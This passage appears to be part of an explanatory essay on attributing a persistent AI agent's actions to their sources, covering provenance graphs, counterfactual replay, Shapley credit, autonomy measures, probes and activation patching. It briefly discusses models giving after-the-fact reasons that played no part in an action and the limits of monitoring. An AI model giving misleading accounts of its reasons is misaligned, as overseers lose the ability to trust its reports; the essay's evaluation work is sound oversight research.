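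Suppose an agent writes to its owner: "You haven't been to the gym since May. Shall I cancel the membership?" Tracing this message through the logs might lead to four sources.

| Source | Who wrote or set it | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat at 14:30 | The owner, in the settings | The moment |
| Memory note from Tuesday: "Gym unused since May, £40 a month" | The agent | Most of the content |
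| Calendar and an email from the bank | The owner and the bank | The facts in the note |
| Standing instruction: "Look out for ways to save money" | The owner, in March | The goal |

Here the agent itself connected the calendar with the bank's email, but the goal came from the owner's standing instruction. The result would be more interesting if nobody had asked for anything of the kind and the agent's note had instead ended with "suggest cancelling things the owner doesn't use". The goal would then first appear in text that the agent wrote.

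The evaluator should mark which items the agent wrote and keep tracing, because the agent may have copied them, as with the Moltbook checklists. For each note the agent wrote, the evaluator has to look up what input the agent had at the time, and continue back until the trail reaches an outside source or stops.

Software can draw some of these links automatically. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a security system, builds a graph from the user's prompt and every tool call, and records where each value in a call came from. If it can't identify a source, it labels the source "unknown" and treats it as hostile. An evaluator needs a similar rule that treats an unknown source as a gap in the record, not as the agent's own idea.

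Deciding what counts as a link is difficult. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) links an earlier output to a later tool call only if an identifier, such as a web address or file name, matches uniquely. Such links are usually right, but they miss anything the agent has put into its own words, so the method would not connect "save money" with a question about a gym. One could instead link each action to everything in the model's input, because the network processes all of it. An input of 40 messages and files would then give each action 40 links, though most of those items may not have affected it.

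Lewis traced a real example by hand. On 29 January an agent called eudaemon_0 began writing on Moltbook about *riya* and *ikhlas*, Islamic terms for acting for show and acting sincerely. Lewis searched a dataset of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments and found that another agent, AI-Noon, had been the first to mention *ikhlas*, in a comment that morning. That evening AI-Noon commented on one of eudaemon_0's first posts, and within hours eudaemon_0 was using the terms. AI-Noon assists a Muslim household in Singapore, and its harness has Sufi teachings and prayer reminders built in.

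If Lewis is right, a theme in eudaemon_0's posts came from the settings of somebody else's agent, which complicates the claim in *When Agents Talk* (2026) that an agent's human creator determines which topics it engages with. But the evidence consists of matching words and the order of events. Both terms are also likely to be in the training data of any large language model, and without eudaemon_0's own logs we can't check whether it had read AI-Noon's comments. Even with the logs, a graph would show only that the comments were available to it. To find out whether they influenced its posts, someone would have to remove them and run the agent again.

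### Replaying the moment with one thing changed

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes how to trace an agent's action back to its source. The evaluator restores the exact context the agent had at a chosen step, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the whole message history. They then make one change, such as editing the history, replacing a tool's result, forcing a different action or swapping the model, and run the agent from that step many times. Having a language model read the transcript and name the decisive step works badly. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on a 2025 benchmark.

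To test whether the memory note led the agent to ask about the gym membership, the evaluator restores the agent to its state on Thursday at 14:30 and runs it 20 times without changing anything. It asks about the membership in 18 runs. The evaluator then replaces the note with an unrelated one of similar length, and the agent asks in 3 of 20 runs. The rate falls from 90% to 15%, a drop of 75 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 46 to 87). If the note made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in a million, so the note was clearly an important cause.

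One run of each version wouldn't have been enough. Even if the agent's true rate of asking the question is 90% with the note and 15% without it, a single pair of runs has only a 77% chance of showing the question with the note and no question without it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results, replays the rest, and attributes any change in the agent's behavior to the missing document alone. That inference is safe only if the agent would have behaved exactly the same way in a replay with the document included.

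The evaluator replaced the note instead of deleting it because a deletion can itself change the agent's behavior. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects plain removal of a step because it puts the system in a situation unlike those it normally encounters. For example, an agent might write to its owner just because its memory file is empty. A replacement can also have effects of its own, so it is worth trying several.

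The length of the replay also matters. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that repeating a whole task is costly and hard to interpret, because the runs diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Its method keeps everything before one decision fixed and samples only that decision, with and without the edit. This suits a single message like the one about the gym, but testing a goal that an agent pursues over several days requires more runs, and longer ones.

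Replay can also show when an action became mostly settled. Shah restarts a run from each step in turn, changing nothing, so that the model decides again. Restarting from an early step also repeats all the later decisions, which can make an irrelevant early step look important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. For Reef's midnight greeting, an evaluator could restart the agent just after the loop warning, and again just after it failed to open that day's memory file. If it sent a greeting in 2 of 20 runs from the first point and 19 of 20 from the second, the attempt to open the file would be the likely turning point.

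### Joint causes, backup causes and imperfect replays

Removing one suspected cause at a time can mislead when causes work together. Suppose both the memory note and the instruction to save money might have caused the question about the gym. The table shows two possible sets of results.

| What the agent still has | Joint causes | Backup causes |
|---|---|---|
| The note and the instruction | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
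| Only the instruction | 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Only the note | 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Neither | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With joint causes, the agent usually needs both to act. Removing either one lowers the rate by 75 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by only 90, not 150. With backup causes, either is enough, so an evaluator who removed them one at a time would see no change and wrongly rule out both. Backup causes are probably common in agents with memory, because the same fact often ends up in a daily log, a long-term memory file and the conversation. A provenance graph helps by showing where all the copies are.

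Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the effect of adding each cause over every possible order. In the joint case, the note adds 15 points if it comes first and 75 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 45. The instruction also gets 45. Shah tested the method on a simulated run with two planted joint causes and an irrelevant third step. It gave the two causes 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step about zero, and these scores added up to almost exactly the right total. The test is a useful check, but real agents are messier than a three-step simulation.

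Shapley values can be the same whether both causes are needed or either is enough. In the backup case, each cause adds 90 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each again gets 45. But an owner who wants to stop the messages has to remove only one cause when both are needed, and both causes in the backup case. The evaluator should therefore report the whole table where possible. Ten suspected causes would require 1,024 combinations, or 20,480 runs at 20 runs per combination, so Shah's software samples some of the orders instead.

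When several agents exchange messages, the suspected cause of one agent's action may be another agent's message. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method called C3 that keeps the earlier history fixed, samples different messages from one agent, and measures how the group's results change. An evaluator could use C3 to test whether one agent's proposal led the others to join in.

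All of this assumes the replay is faithful, but hosted models don't always repeat themselves, even at a temperature of zero. Shah reports how often the replayed actions match the originals, and found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed repeated itself exactly. The unchanged runs are therefore an essential check. If the restored agent asks about the gym in only 2 of 20 unchanged runs, the original message may have been an unlikely output, or the replay may be missing something that prompted it. We can't tell which from the count alone.

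The outside world is harder to restore than the agent. Recorded tool results cover only what the agent did the first time, so if it opens a different file or runs a different search, someone has to supply a plausible result. An evaluator also can't let 20 copies of an agent send real emails. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves tools with real side effects for later work. Sometimes the model itself is no longer available, as after the attack on Hugging Face. Most of these problems are easier to deal with before an incident than after. An owner who may later want to know why an agent acted should save its files, its full input and the exact model version every time it wakes up, even when nothing happens.

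## Measuring how far internal state determines an action

Replaying a single moment can show that one note or instruction led an agent to act. Some researchers have tried to measure more generally how much of a system's behaviour comes from its own state and how much from its surroundings. They have mostly worked with tiny simulated creatures whose internal states they can list completely. Nobody can do that for a large language model, so researchers train classifiers to read parts of its internal state, which gives weaker evidence.

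### Predicting a system from its own past

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is −Σ p·log₂ p, which gives 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 bits for a coin that always lands heads. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

Several measures of autonomy rest on the idea that if a system partly determines its own behaviour, its past should help predict what it does next, even when we already know what its environment has been doing. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) applies this idea using regression, which fits a prediction formula to data. Granger causality comes from econometrics, where one data series "causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other.

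Suppose an evaluator counts the emails an agent receives each hour and the messages it sends. They fit one formula that predicts the messages from earlier emails only, with errors ε, and another that also uses the agent's own earlier messages, with errors ε′. The agent's Granger autonomy is:

G = ln(var(ε) / var(ε′))

If the agent's own past reduces the error variance from 9 to 4, G is ln(9/4), or about 0.81. If it doesn't reduce the variance, G is 0.

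*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010) extends the measure to groups of variables, because a variable measured alone can appear less autonomous than it is. If a variable predicts its own future well and an exact copy of it is added to the system, each copy appears to have no autonomy, because the other predicts it equally well. The two together are as autonomous as before. This could easily happen with an agent whose notes a backup program copies to another folder. If the evaluator counts the backup as part of the environment, the agent's own notes will seem to add nothing to the prediction.

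Granger autonomy uses linear formulas, so it can miss some dependence on internal state. For example, suppose a button toggles a lamp on and off, and somebody presses it at random on half of all ticks. The lamp's previous state and the button together determine whether the lamp is on, but neither helps predict this alone, and a linear formula that includes both still does no better than chance. The lamp's Granger autonomy is therefore 0, although nobody could predict whether the lamp is on without knowing its previous state.

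### Four small machines

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, in *Autonomy* (2008), proposed a measure based on entropy, which doesn't have this limitation:

A = H(V(t) | past E) − H(V(t) | V(t − 1), past E)

V(t) is the system's state at tick t, and "past E" is the environment's history over the last few ticks. A therefore measures how much learning the system's previous state reduces uncertainty when the environment's recent history is already known. If the data follow a normal distribution and both measures use the same stretch of the past, Granger autonomy is twice A, with entropy measured in natural units instead of bits.

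Suppose the environment sends a random 0 or 1 on every tick, and the evaluator looks back over the last four ticks. The table shows the uncertainty, in bits, about the next state of several simple machines.

| Machine | Knowing recent inputs | Also knowing the previous state | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between 0 and 1, whatever the input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
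| Follows a random order from 100 ticks ago | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips a coin on every tick | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The copying machine does what the last input specified, so knowing its previous state doesn't improve the prediction. The alternating machine ignores its inputs, so an evaluator can only guess its next state from them but can always predict it from the previous state. It therefore gets the highest score possible for a machine with two states, although all it does is alternate. That score assumes that the evaluator doesn't know which ticks are even. If the evaluator treats the clock as part of the environment and the machine always starts at 0, the time alone predicts the state, and A falls to 0.

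The third machine received one order on its first day, either 1 for "post every morning" or 0 for "never post", and has obeyed it ever since. The last four inputs don't predict whether it will post, but its previous state predicts it perfectly, so obedience to an old order can be mistaken for autonomy. If the evaluator looks back 100 ticks instead of four, the record includes the order and A falls to 0.

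The coin-flipping machine scores 0, which seems right, because its behaviour doesn't depend on its state. But a machine that flipped a coin once and has stuck to the result would score 1 bit, and including earlier inputs wouldn't change the score because no input ever determined the result.

If the window of past inputs is too short to include every instruction a persistent agent received, the evaluator can mistake old orders for autonomy, but lengthening the window creates a statistical problem. A year of half-hourly ticks gives 17,520 observations. With one on/off input and a window of four ticks, there are 16 possible histories, and each occurs about 1,100 times if the inputs are random. With a window of 20 ticks, or ten hours, there are more than a million possible histories, and nearly every one in the log occurs only once. Each history then seems to predict the agent's next state perfectly,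 because the evaluator has never seen it followed by anything else. The estimate of A therefore falls to about 0, which indicates no autonomy, for any agent.

A single agent's log may also be the wrong kind of data. If an agent received one order and obeyed it all year, its behaviour never varied, so there is no uncertainty to explain and A is 0. Measuring the order's effect requires data from many agents or runs that received different orders.

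### Two explanations of one record

Another difficulty is that agents change their surroundings. Suppose an agent posts every other day, and a shared calendar always shows the next day's activity. The agent may be writing its plans in the calendar, or it may be following a calendar that somebody else fills in. The record is the same in both cases. If the calendar counts as part of the environment, A is 0 in both, because the calendar already predicts what the agent will do.

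Bertschinger and colleagues suggest a different measure for systems that control their environment, which leaves the environment out:

A* = H(V(t)) − H(V(t) | V(t − 1))

In the calendar example, A* is 1 bit in both cases, because the agent's previous state predicts its next one. A* is therefore wrong about the agent that follows somebody else's plans, while A is wrong about the agent that writes its own. When an agent and its environment influence each other, as they do for almost any agent with tools, an evaluator can't tell from the record alone which measure is right. The evaluator can find out by changing a calendar entry and seeing whether the agent follows it. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure for this purpose, but using it requires knowing how the parts of the system and its environment affect one another.

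Even the causal version doesn't resolve the lamp example. A is 1 bit for the lamp and A* is 0, but neither value is satisfactory, because the button and the lamp's previous state jointly determine the outcome. Many of an agent's actions have joint causes like this, and there may be no good answer to what percentage of such an action came from inside the agent.

The scores also depend on where the evaluator draws the agent's boundary. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) show that neither A nor A* can fall when the boundary widens to include more of the environment. Counting the timer and the calendar as parts of the agent can therefore raise its score, which gives the evaluator another reason to fix the boundary before looking at the data. Krakauer and colleagues propose using this property to find biological individuals without deciding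 in advance what counts as one, by adding one variable at a time until autonomy stops increasing.

### Ninety-seven agents that finished the course

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared many such measures on simulated agents small enough to analyse completely. Each agent had a network of on/off units, with four or five sensors, up to four hidden units and three motor units. Selection and random mutation over 50,000 or 150,000 generations shaped both the networks' wiring and what each unit did.

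The agents had to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns. In the simplest version, the symbols always meant the same thing. In the second, their meanings changed at random between trials, so an agent had to work out which symbol meant left and remember it. The third used four symbols with random meanings. Albantakis ran 50 separate evolutions for each version and kept the 97 final agents that completed every path, with 50 from the first version, 31 from the second and 16 from the third.

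With a window of four ticks, A was close to 0 bits for the agents that didn't need to remember the symbols and about 1 bit for the others. A hardly varied within each version of the task. The extra bit was probably the agent's memory of what the symbols meant in that trial, since "1 means left" or "1 means right" is exactly one bit. The agent had learned this from its environment more than four ticks earlier, so these agents closely resemble the machine that follows an old order. Albantakis expects that the bit might disappear with a longer window.

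But Albantakis allows that memory may count toward autonomy. With a long enough window, A may measure only random noise inside the system, which would be an odd definition of autonomy. An agent that remembers what it learned an hour ago depends less on its current input, even if everything it remembers came from outside. This seems right, and is a good reason to report separately how much an agent relies on its memory and where its contents came from.

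Albantakis also calculated the share of direct causes of each agent's movements that lay in its hidden units rather than its sensors. This share varied widely among agents that had completed the same version of the task, and it didn't correlate with any of the other measures. In one agent from the simplest version, the hidden share was large although the causal version of A was low. The two can differ because A measures how the system's next state depends on its previous one, while the hidden share measures only what produced the movements.

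The agents were equally successful but didn't necessarily behave the same way. Some may have managed without remembering the symbols by taking extra steps, and two of the 16 in the four-symbol version didn't use the turn symbols at all. Some of the variation in the hidden share may therefore reflect different ways of moving along the path, which a patient observer could have noticed from outside. Even so, an evaluator who had only the scores would know that all 97 agents had finished, but not how much each relied on its internal state.

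### Setting the internal state by hand

The observational version of A is calculated only from states that occurred while the agent was doing its task. The causal version is calculated by putting the system into every possible state and recording what follows. In Albantakis's data, the two versions had a correlation of 0.70, but the causal version varied considerably between agents doing the same task, while the observational version didn't.

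One reason for the difference is that a system may never enter some of its states during a test. Suppose an agent keeps a note of when its owner last replied and will phone the owner's office after a full day of silence. If the owner replies within an hour throughout the test, the note never leads to a call and seems irrelevant. But if an evaluator changes the note to show that the last reply came more than a day ago, the agent will phone the office.

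Intervening also separates things that always change together, as in the calendar example. The replay experiments that replace a memory note apply the same reasoning to one suspected cause, while the causal measures apply it to every internal state.

The drawback is that someone has to decide how much weight each state gets. Albantakis weights all states equally, including some that the agent might never reach by itself, which describes what the mechanism could do. Bertschinger and colleagues weight states by how often they occur, which is closer to what the mechanism does in practice. An owner who wants to know why the agent took a particular action needs the causes of that action rather than an average over states.

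### Tracing the causes of causes

*When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to do this for similar simulated agents. Each agent had at most eight on/off units: two sensors, two motors and four hidden units. It moved left or right at the bottom of a small grid while a block fell diagonally towards it. It had to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others.

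The method takes the state of the motors at one moment and searches the previous moment for the combination of sensors and hidden units that best accounts for it. In simplified form, the strength of a cause is:

α = log₂(p(cause | action) / p(cause | link cut))

In one example, the left motor was off because of the states of one sensor and one hidden unit. This causal link had a strength of 1.415 bits, meaning that knowing the motor was off made that combination of states about 2.7 times as probable. Since one of the two units was hidden, half of the strength counts as internal. The agent's other sensor was connected directly to both motors but did not help cause this movement, though it contributed to another one 17 ticks later. Neither a wiring diagram alone nor an average over all the agent's movements would have shown this.

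Juel and colleagues then looked for the causes of those causes, and repeated the search until only sensors were left or they had gone back 15 ticks. They compared three conditions, each with 50 separately evolved populations.

| Condition | Blocks to catch | Blocks to avoid | Sensors | Populations reaching 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Size 1 | Size 3 | 2 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | Size 1 | Size 3 | 1 | 11 of 50 |
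| Hard task | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 2 | 48 of 50 |

With one sensor or a harder task, an agent has to combine information from several moments to tell the blocks apart. In both conditions, the causal chains were stronger in total and lasted longer inside the agent than in the baseline. But hidden units had a larger share of the causal strength only in the one-sensor condition. In the hard task, the agents relied more on both hidden units and sensors, so that share stayed about the same.

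An evaluator should report the length of the chain as well as the internal share, because an agent that checks its email constantly and thinks hard about each message could have the same internal share as one that does little of either.

The one-sensor results come mainly from the 11 populations that succeeded, so they don't represent all the agents that evolved with one sensor. Juel and colleagues point out that philosophers still disagree about whether a cause of an action's cause is also a cause of the action. The search stops after 15 ticks, so it would miss a chain that leads to a sensor on the sixteenth. The method can show that no recent input fully accounts for a movement, but it can't show that the agent chose its own goal. In these experiments, the researchers set the goal by deciding which agents would reproduce.

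### Why the exact measures stop at small networks

The causal measures require a complete table of what the system does next from every possible state. Eight on/off units have 256 states, and the largest networks Albantakis allowed, with 12 units, have 4,096. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight language model from OpenAI, represents each token at each layer with 2,880 numbers. Even if each number could only be on or off, one token at one layer would have about 10^867 possible states.

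The search for causes grows in the same way. With six sensors and hidden units in total, there are 63 combinations that could be the cause of a movement, and with 60 there are more than a quintillion.

Approximations can extend some of these measures to larger systems. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) introduces an algorithm for calculating an information-theoretic measure of autonomy in agents that learn from rewards. For an agent built on a language model, an evaluator can also treat each memory file or instruction as a single unit that is either present or absent, as in the replay experiments. This shows which files or instructions affected the action, but not what happened inside the model when it read them.

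### Reading a language model's map and plan

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internal state of GPT-OSS-20B while the model moved through simple mazes. It received the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls.

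Arghal and colleagues first tested the model's behaviour. It made more mistakes in larger and more crowded mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. This is plausible, since the prompt hadn't told the model to collect useless keys, but the experiment didn't test it.

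Behaviour alone often can't show why a move was wrong. The model may have been heading for something else, or it may have misjudged where the goal was. To distinguish these cases, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict some fact from a model's internal activity. Given that activity and the coordinates of a square, the probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every square produced a map of the maze as the model seemed to represent it.

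The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. A simpler, linear probe identified 39%, which suggests that the model stores the information in a complicated form. The maps spread the agent and the goal over several neighbouring squares, but the most likely position was on average less than two steps from the true one.

The researchers then checked the model's moves against these maps. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right according to the map, so a mistaken idea of the maze could explain many of the errors. But a slightly wrong map will fit some mistakes by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the map, about 87% against 82.5%. We would expect the opposite if the probe had recovered exactly the map the model was using. Arghal and colleagues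 attributed this to the blurring and got better results by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal. That is reasonable, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

They trained another set of probes to predict the model's next ten moves at once. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had written any reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is a weak baseline, since a path often continues in the same direction for several steps. Even so, the model's activity seems to contain some information about moves it hasn't made yet.

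### Information that a model has but may not use

A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the information from the model's internal state, but not that the model uses it to choose its actions. Someone might be able to work out the time of day from a weather station's readings, even though the station doesn't use the time to measure the temperature.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information a probe finds, by copying internal activity from one run into another and checking whether the action changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this with mazes in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the places where their probes had read a map of the maze, had no effect. The model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers, either at the tokens that described the maze or just before the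 model output its move. Replacing everything the model has computed about a maze is not very different from showing it another maze, so this result does little to confirm that the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and leave the causal question open.

For a persistent agent, probes are most useful within a single run. Between wake-ups, the agent's state is mostly in files, which an evaluator can read. During a run, a probe might show that the model was already likely to message its owner before it opened the email it later gave as the reason. The evaluator would need access to the model's internal activity, which the makers of the strongest commercial models don't usually give customers, and enough earlier examples to train the probe.

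Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose combining internal measurements with behavioural ones. They would give each agent five scores between 0 and 1 instead of a single success rate:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Whether the agent responds to relevant changes and ignores irrelevant ones |
| Temporal continuity | Whether it keeps track of earlier facts and commitments |
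| Multimodal coordination | Whether it combines information from different tools or kinds of input |
| Adaptive interaction | Whether it changes strategy after a failure |
| Metacognitive monitoring | Whether it tracks its own reliability and acts accordingly |

The scores come from observable behaviour, including how the agent responds when the evaluator changes something. To test temporal continuity, for example, the evaluator can plant a fact that contradicts a later one, increase the time between a fact and its use, or continue the session until the early part no longer fits in the model's input. Upreti and colleagues would add long-term observation of agents in real use and, where possible, probes and similar methods. They call this last approach the most precise and least scalable of the three.

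Their central prediction is that agents with the same success rate will have different profiles, and that the differences will predict how the agents fail. They haven't tested it yet, and the profiles in the paper are only illustrations. None of the five scores directly measures initiative. An agent that faithfully carries out an old instruction would score well on temporal continuity, but that score doesn't show who wanted the task done. For measuring initiative, the method of changing one thing at a time is more useful than the profile.

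### What the model writes about itself

Asking the agent why it acted is much easier than any of this, and the answer is sometimes informative. Upreti and colleagues cite research showing that the confidence models report correlates with whether they are right. But they also cite evidence that models often fail to apply information about their own abilities to new tasks, or to use it when choosing what to do.

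An explanation of a past action is less reliable still. The model usually writes it in a new call, from the text in its context, and can give a sensible reason even if that reason played no part in the action. If an agent's log shows an email from the bank followed by a question about the gym, anyone reading the log could guess that the email prompted the question. The agent's explanation may be the same kind of guess. Upreti and colleagues suggest comparing the confidence a model reports with internal signals that predict whether it is right. An evaluator could similarly compare the reasons a model reports with its internal signals, if a probe can detect those reasons.

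Reasoning that the model writes before it acts is better evidence, because it becomes part of the input the model uses to produce the action. In the maze experiments, the move was almost certain by the time the model had finished reasoning. This suggests a close connection between the text and the move, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons determined the move. The probes could predict the next move better than chance before the reasoning began, so the model may sometimes have leaned towards a move first and then written an argument for it.

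An evaluator who can edit the agent's written reasoning can test whether a stated reason affected the action by replaying the moment with only that reason changed. If the agent asks about the gym just as often without the sentence about the bank's email, that sentence probably wasn't necessary, though either it or the email itself may be enough to prompt the question.

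## The enactive and dynamical objections to input-output testing

Benchmarks, replays and measures of internal causation all divide an agent's activity into inputs and outputs. Two objections challenge this. According to the dynamical objection, an agent and its environment continuously change each other, so dividing the process into inputs and outputs misdescribes it. According to the enactive objection, only a system that maintains itself can take the initiative, so testing behaviour examines the wrong thing. The same people often make both objections, but they need different replies because the first is about how to study a system and the second is about which systems can have initiative at all.

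### The governor and the steam engine

A steam engine in a cotton mill should turn at a constant speed even when the steam pressure changes or workers start another machine. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder describes two ways to achieve this. A computer could measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to open or close the steam valve, adjust the valve and start again. James Watt's governor has no such steps. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the valve a little. When it slows down, the balls sink and the linkage opens the valve.

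The arms obey this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² · cos θ · sin θ − (g/l) · sin θ − r · dθ/dt

θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the speed of the engine, n the gearing between engine and spindle, l the length of the arms, g gravity and r friction. If the speed stayed fixed, the arms would settle where cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, that is about 38 degrees when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second and 57 degrees at 6. But the speed doesn't stay fixed, because the angle of the arms controls the valve and the valve changes the speed. Van Gelder argues that the arms and the engine shape each other at every moment, so there is no point at which a measurement ends and a response begins. He suggests that minds may work more like the governor than like the computer.

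Randall Beer, who studies simple simulated animals, applied the same idea to agents in general in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (1995). In simplified form, his account has two equations:

dA/dt = F(A, S(E))

dE/dt = G(E, M(A))

A is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. S describes how the environment affects the agent through its senses, and M describes how the agent affects the environment through its movements. On this account, the environment disturbs a process already under way in the agent rather than determining what the agent does, and the effect depends on the state of that process. Beer therefore treats behaviour as a product of the agent and the environment together.

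The governor example is only a limited objection to input-output testing. An engineer can detach the governor, turn its spindle at chosen speeds and record the angle of the arms. This input-output test recovers the governor's equation correctly. It doesn't show whether the engine will run smoothly, because a governor that works well on one engine can make another speed up and slow down repeatedly. To find that out, the engineer also needs either the engine's equation or a test of the two together.

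### Which variables are the inputs?

Control engineers have a related dispute about where inputs come from. In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, Willems calls the division into inputs and outputs "simply inappropriate" as a starting point for modelling physical systems. A physical law only determines which combinations of values are possible. Ohm's law, V = RI, allows 10 volts and 2 amps in a 5-ohm resistor and rules out 10 volts and 3 amps. It doesn't specify whether the voltage causes the current or the current causes the voltage.

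Willems gives the example of heat flowing into or out of a metal bar. If a heater supplies the heat, the heat is the natural input and the bar's temperature is the output. If the bar is radiating heat, its temperature determines the flow. The same equation describes both cases. Willems therefore starts with all the histories that the laws allow, which he calls the system's behaviour, and only then looks for variables that the laws leave free. These can serve as inputs, because the laws and the starting conditions determine everything else. Sometimes there is more than one way to choose them, as with the resistor.

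Deciding too early which variables are inputs can cause trouble when an engineer joins two systems. Suppose two water tanks have pipes, and for each tank the pressures at the pipe ends are the inputs and the flows are the outputs. When the engineer connects a pipe from one tank to a pipe from the other, the two pressures become equal, and the water leaving one tank enters the other. The connection matches an input with an input and an output with an output, but a standard signal diagram only allows an output to feed an input.

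The choice of inputs and outputs can also create imaginary problems. For example, a spring and damper that close a door gently can be described as a controller that receives the door's angle and produces a force based on the door's angle, speed and acceleration. Engineers usually avoid controllers that work out acceleration from a measured position, because small measurement errors become large ones. That problem doesn't arise here, because the spring and damper don't measure anything.

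Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *On the Abstract Structure of the Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory*, set out what connecting two systems means on this view. The systems share some variables, and the combined system allows only the histories that both of them allow. The combination can behave in ways that neither part's rule suggests. Suppose an agent messages its owner on every day without a meeting in the calendar, and the owner responds to each message by booking a meeting for the next day. Let m(t) be 1 if the agent sends a message on day t, and c(t) be 1 if there is a meeting:

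m(t) = 1 − c(t)

c(t + 1) = m(t)

Together these rules give m(t + 1) = 1 − m(t), so the agent writes every other day. Neither rule specifies a two-day rhythm. If an evaluator keeps the calendar empty for 30 days, the agent sends 30 messages instead of 15. The test identifies the agent's rule but overstates how often the owner will hear from it. There is no good answer to whether the agent or the owner started the rhythm.

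Willems makes an exception for information processing and wherever logic devices are involved, where he accepts that the input-output structure "is often a must". This exception covers a large part of a software agent. The harness assembles a text, sends it to the model and receives another text, so it is clear which is the input. His objection applies better where the agent uses calendars, files and message boards that people and other programs can also change.

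### How far longer tests meet the dynamical objection

Closed-loop tests deal with much of this objection because they leave the agent connected to an environment that responds to it. Powers's test for the controlled variable accounts for feedback in this way, and it still distinguishes what the experimenter changes from what the experimenter measures.

Testing a part in isolation can still underestimate what the whole system can do. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), point out that a controller that responds only to its present input can't recognize a sequence of signals. The same controller may succeed in a moving robot, because the robot's position can reflect the earlier signal. Similarly, a language model that keeps nothing between calls can resume earlier work if it wrote a note and finds it again. An evaluator who tests the model without its files will miss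 this ability.

An evaluator can also measure how much the coupling matters. One group of 20 copies of an agent could run normally for a week while the evaluator records everything they receive. A second group of 20 would start from the same state and receive those recordings at the same times, whatever they did. Suppose 15 copies in the first group settle into sending a summary every Friday, but only two in the second group do. Both groups received the same inputs, so the habit probably depends on the environment responding to what the agent does. If the two groups had behaved alike, the feedback would have made little difference to the habit. The recordings will sometimes make no sense to the second group, for example when a person thanks an agent for a message it never sent. The evaluator should therefore check whether confusion explains the difference.

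Van Gelder's continuous coupling also describes current agents poorly. An agent on a half-hourly heartbeat doesn't process an email that arrives at 14:10 until the harness runs it again at 14:30. The world changes between calls, but the model responds only when it is called. A model that receives sound and video continuously would be closer to the governor.

The objections are still a fair criticism of how evaluators summarize their results. A final bank balance or a count of unprompted messages leaves out how the agent and its surroundings interacted to produce that result. A log of the whole exchange keeps that information, but evaluators have to read the log to use it.

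### Three conditions for being an agent

*Defining Agency* is also the main source for the enactive objection. Barandiaran and colleagues derive three conditions for agency from the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment.

The first is individuality. An agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings without an observer's help. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them, but a bacterium's chemical reactions build a membrane that holds them together. More generally, the paper requires a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation.

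The second condition is that the agent acts by norms of its own, meaning that its interactions can go well or badly for the agent itself. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey gravity, a bacterium can fail to find food, and it dies if this continues.

The third is an asymmetry in who drives the interaction, which is the hardest to define. The authors first consider energy, but a gliding bird steers while the wind supplies most of the energy. They then consider statistical measures of influence, a family that includes Granger autonomy. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it go through almost the same motion on the way down, so a statistical measure would struggle to tell them apart. Their own answer is that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it interacts:

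dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q

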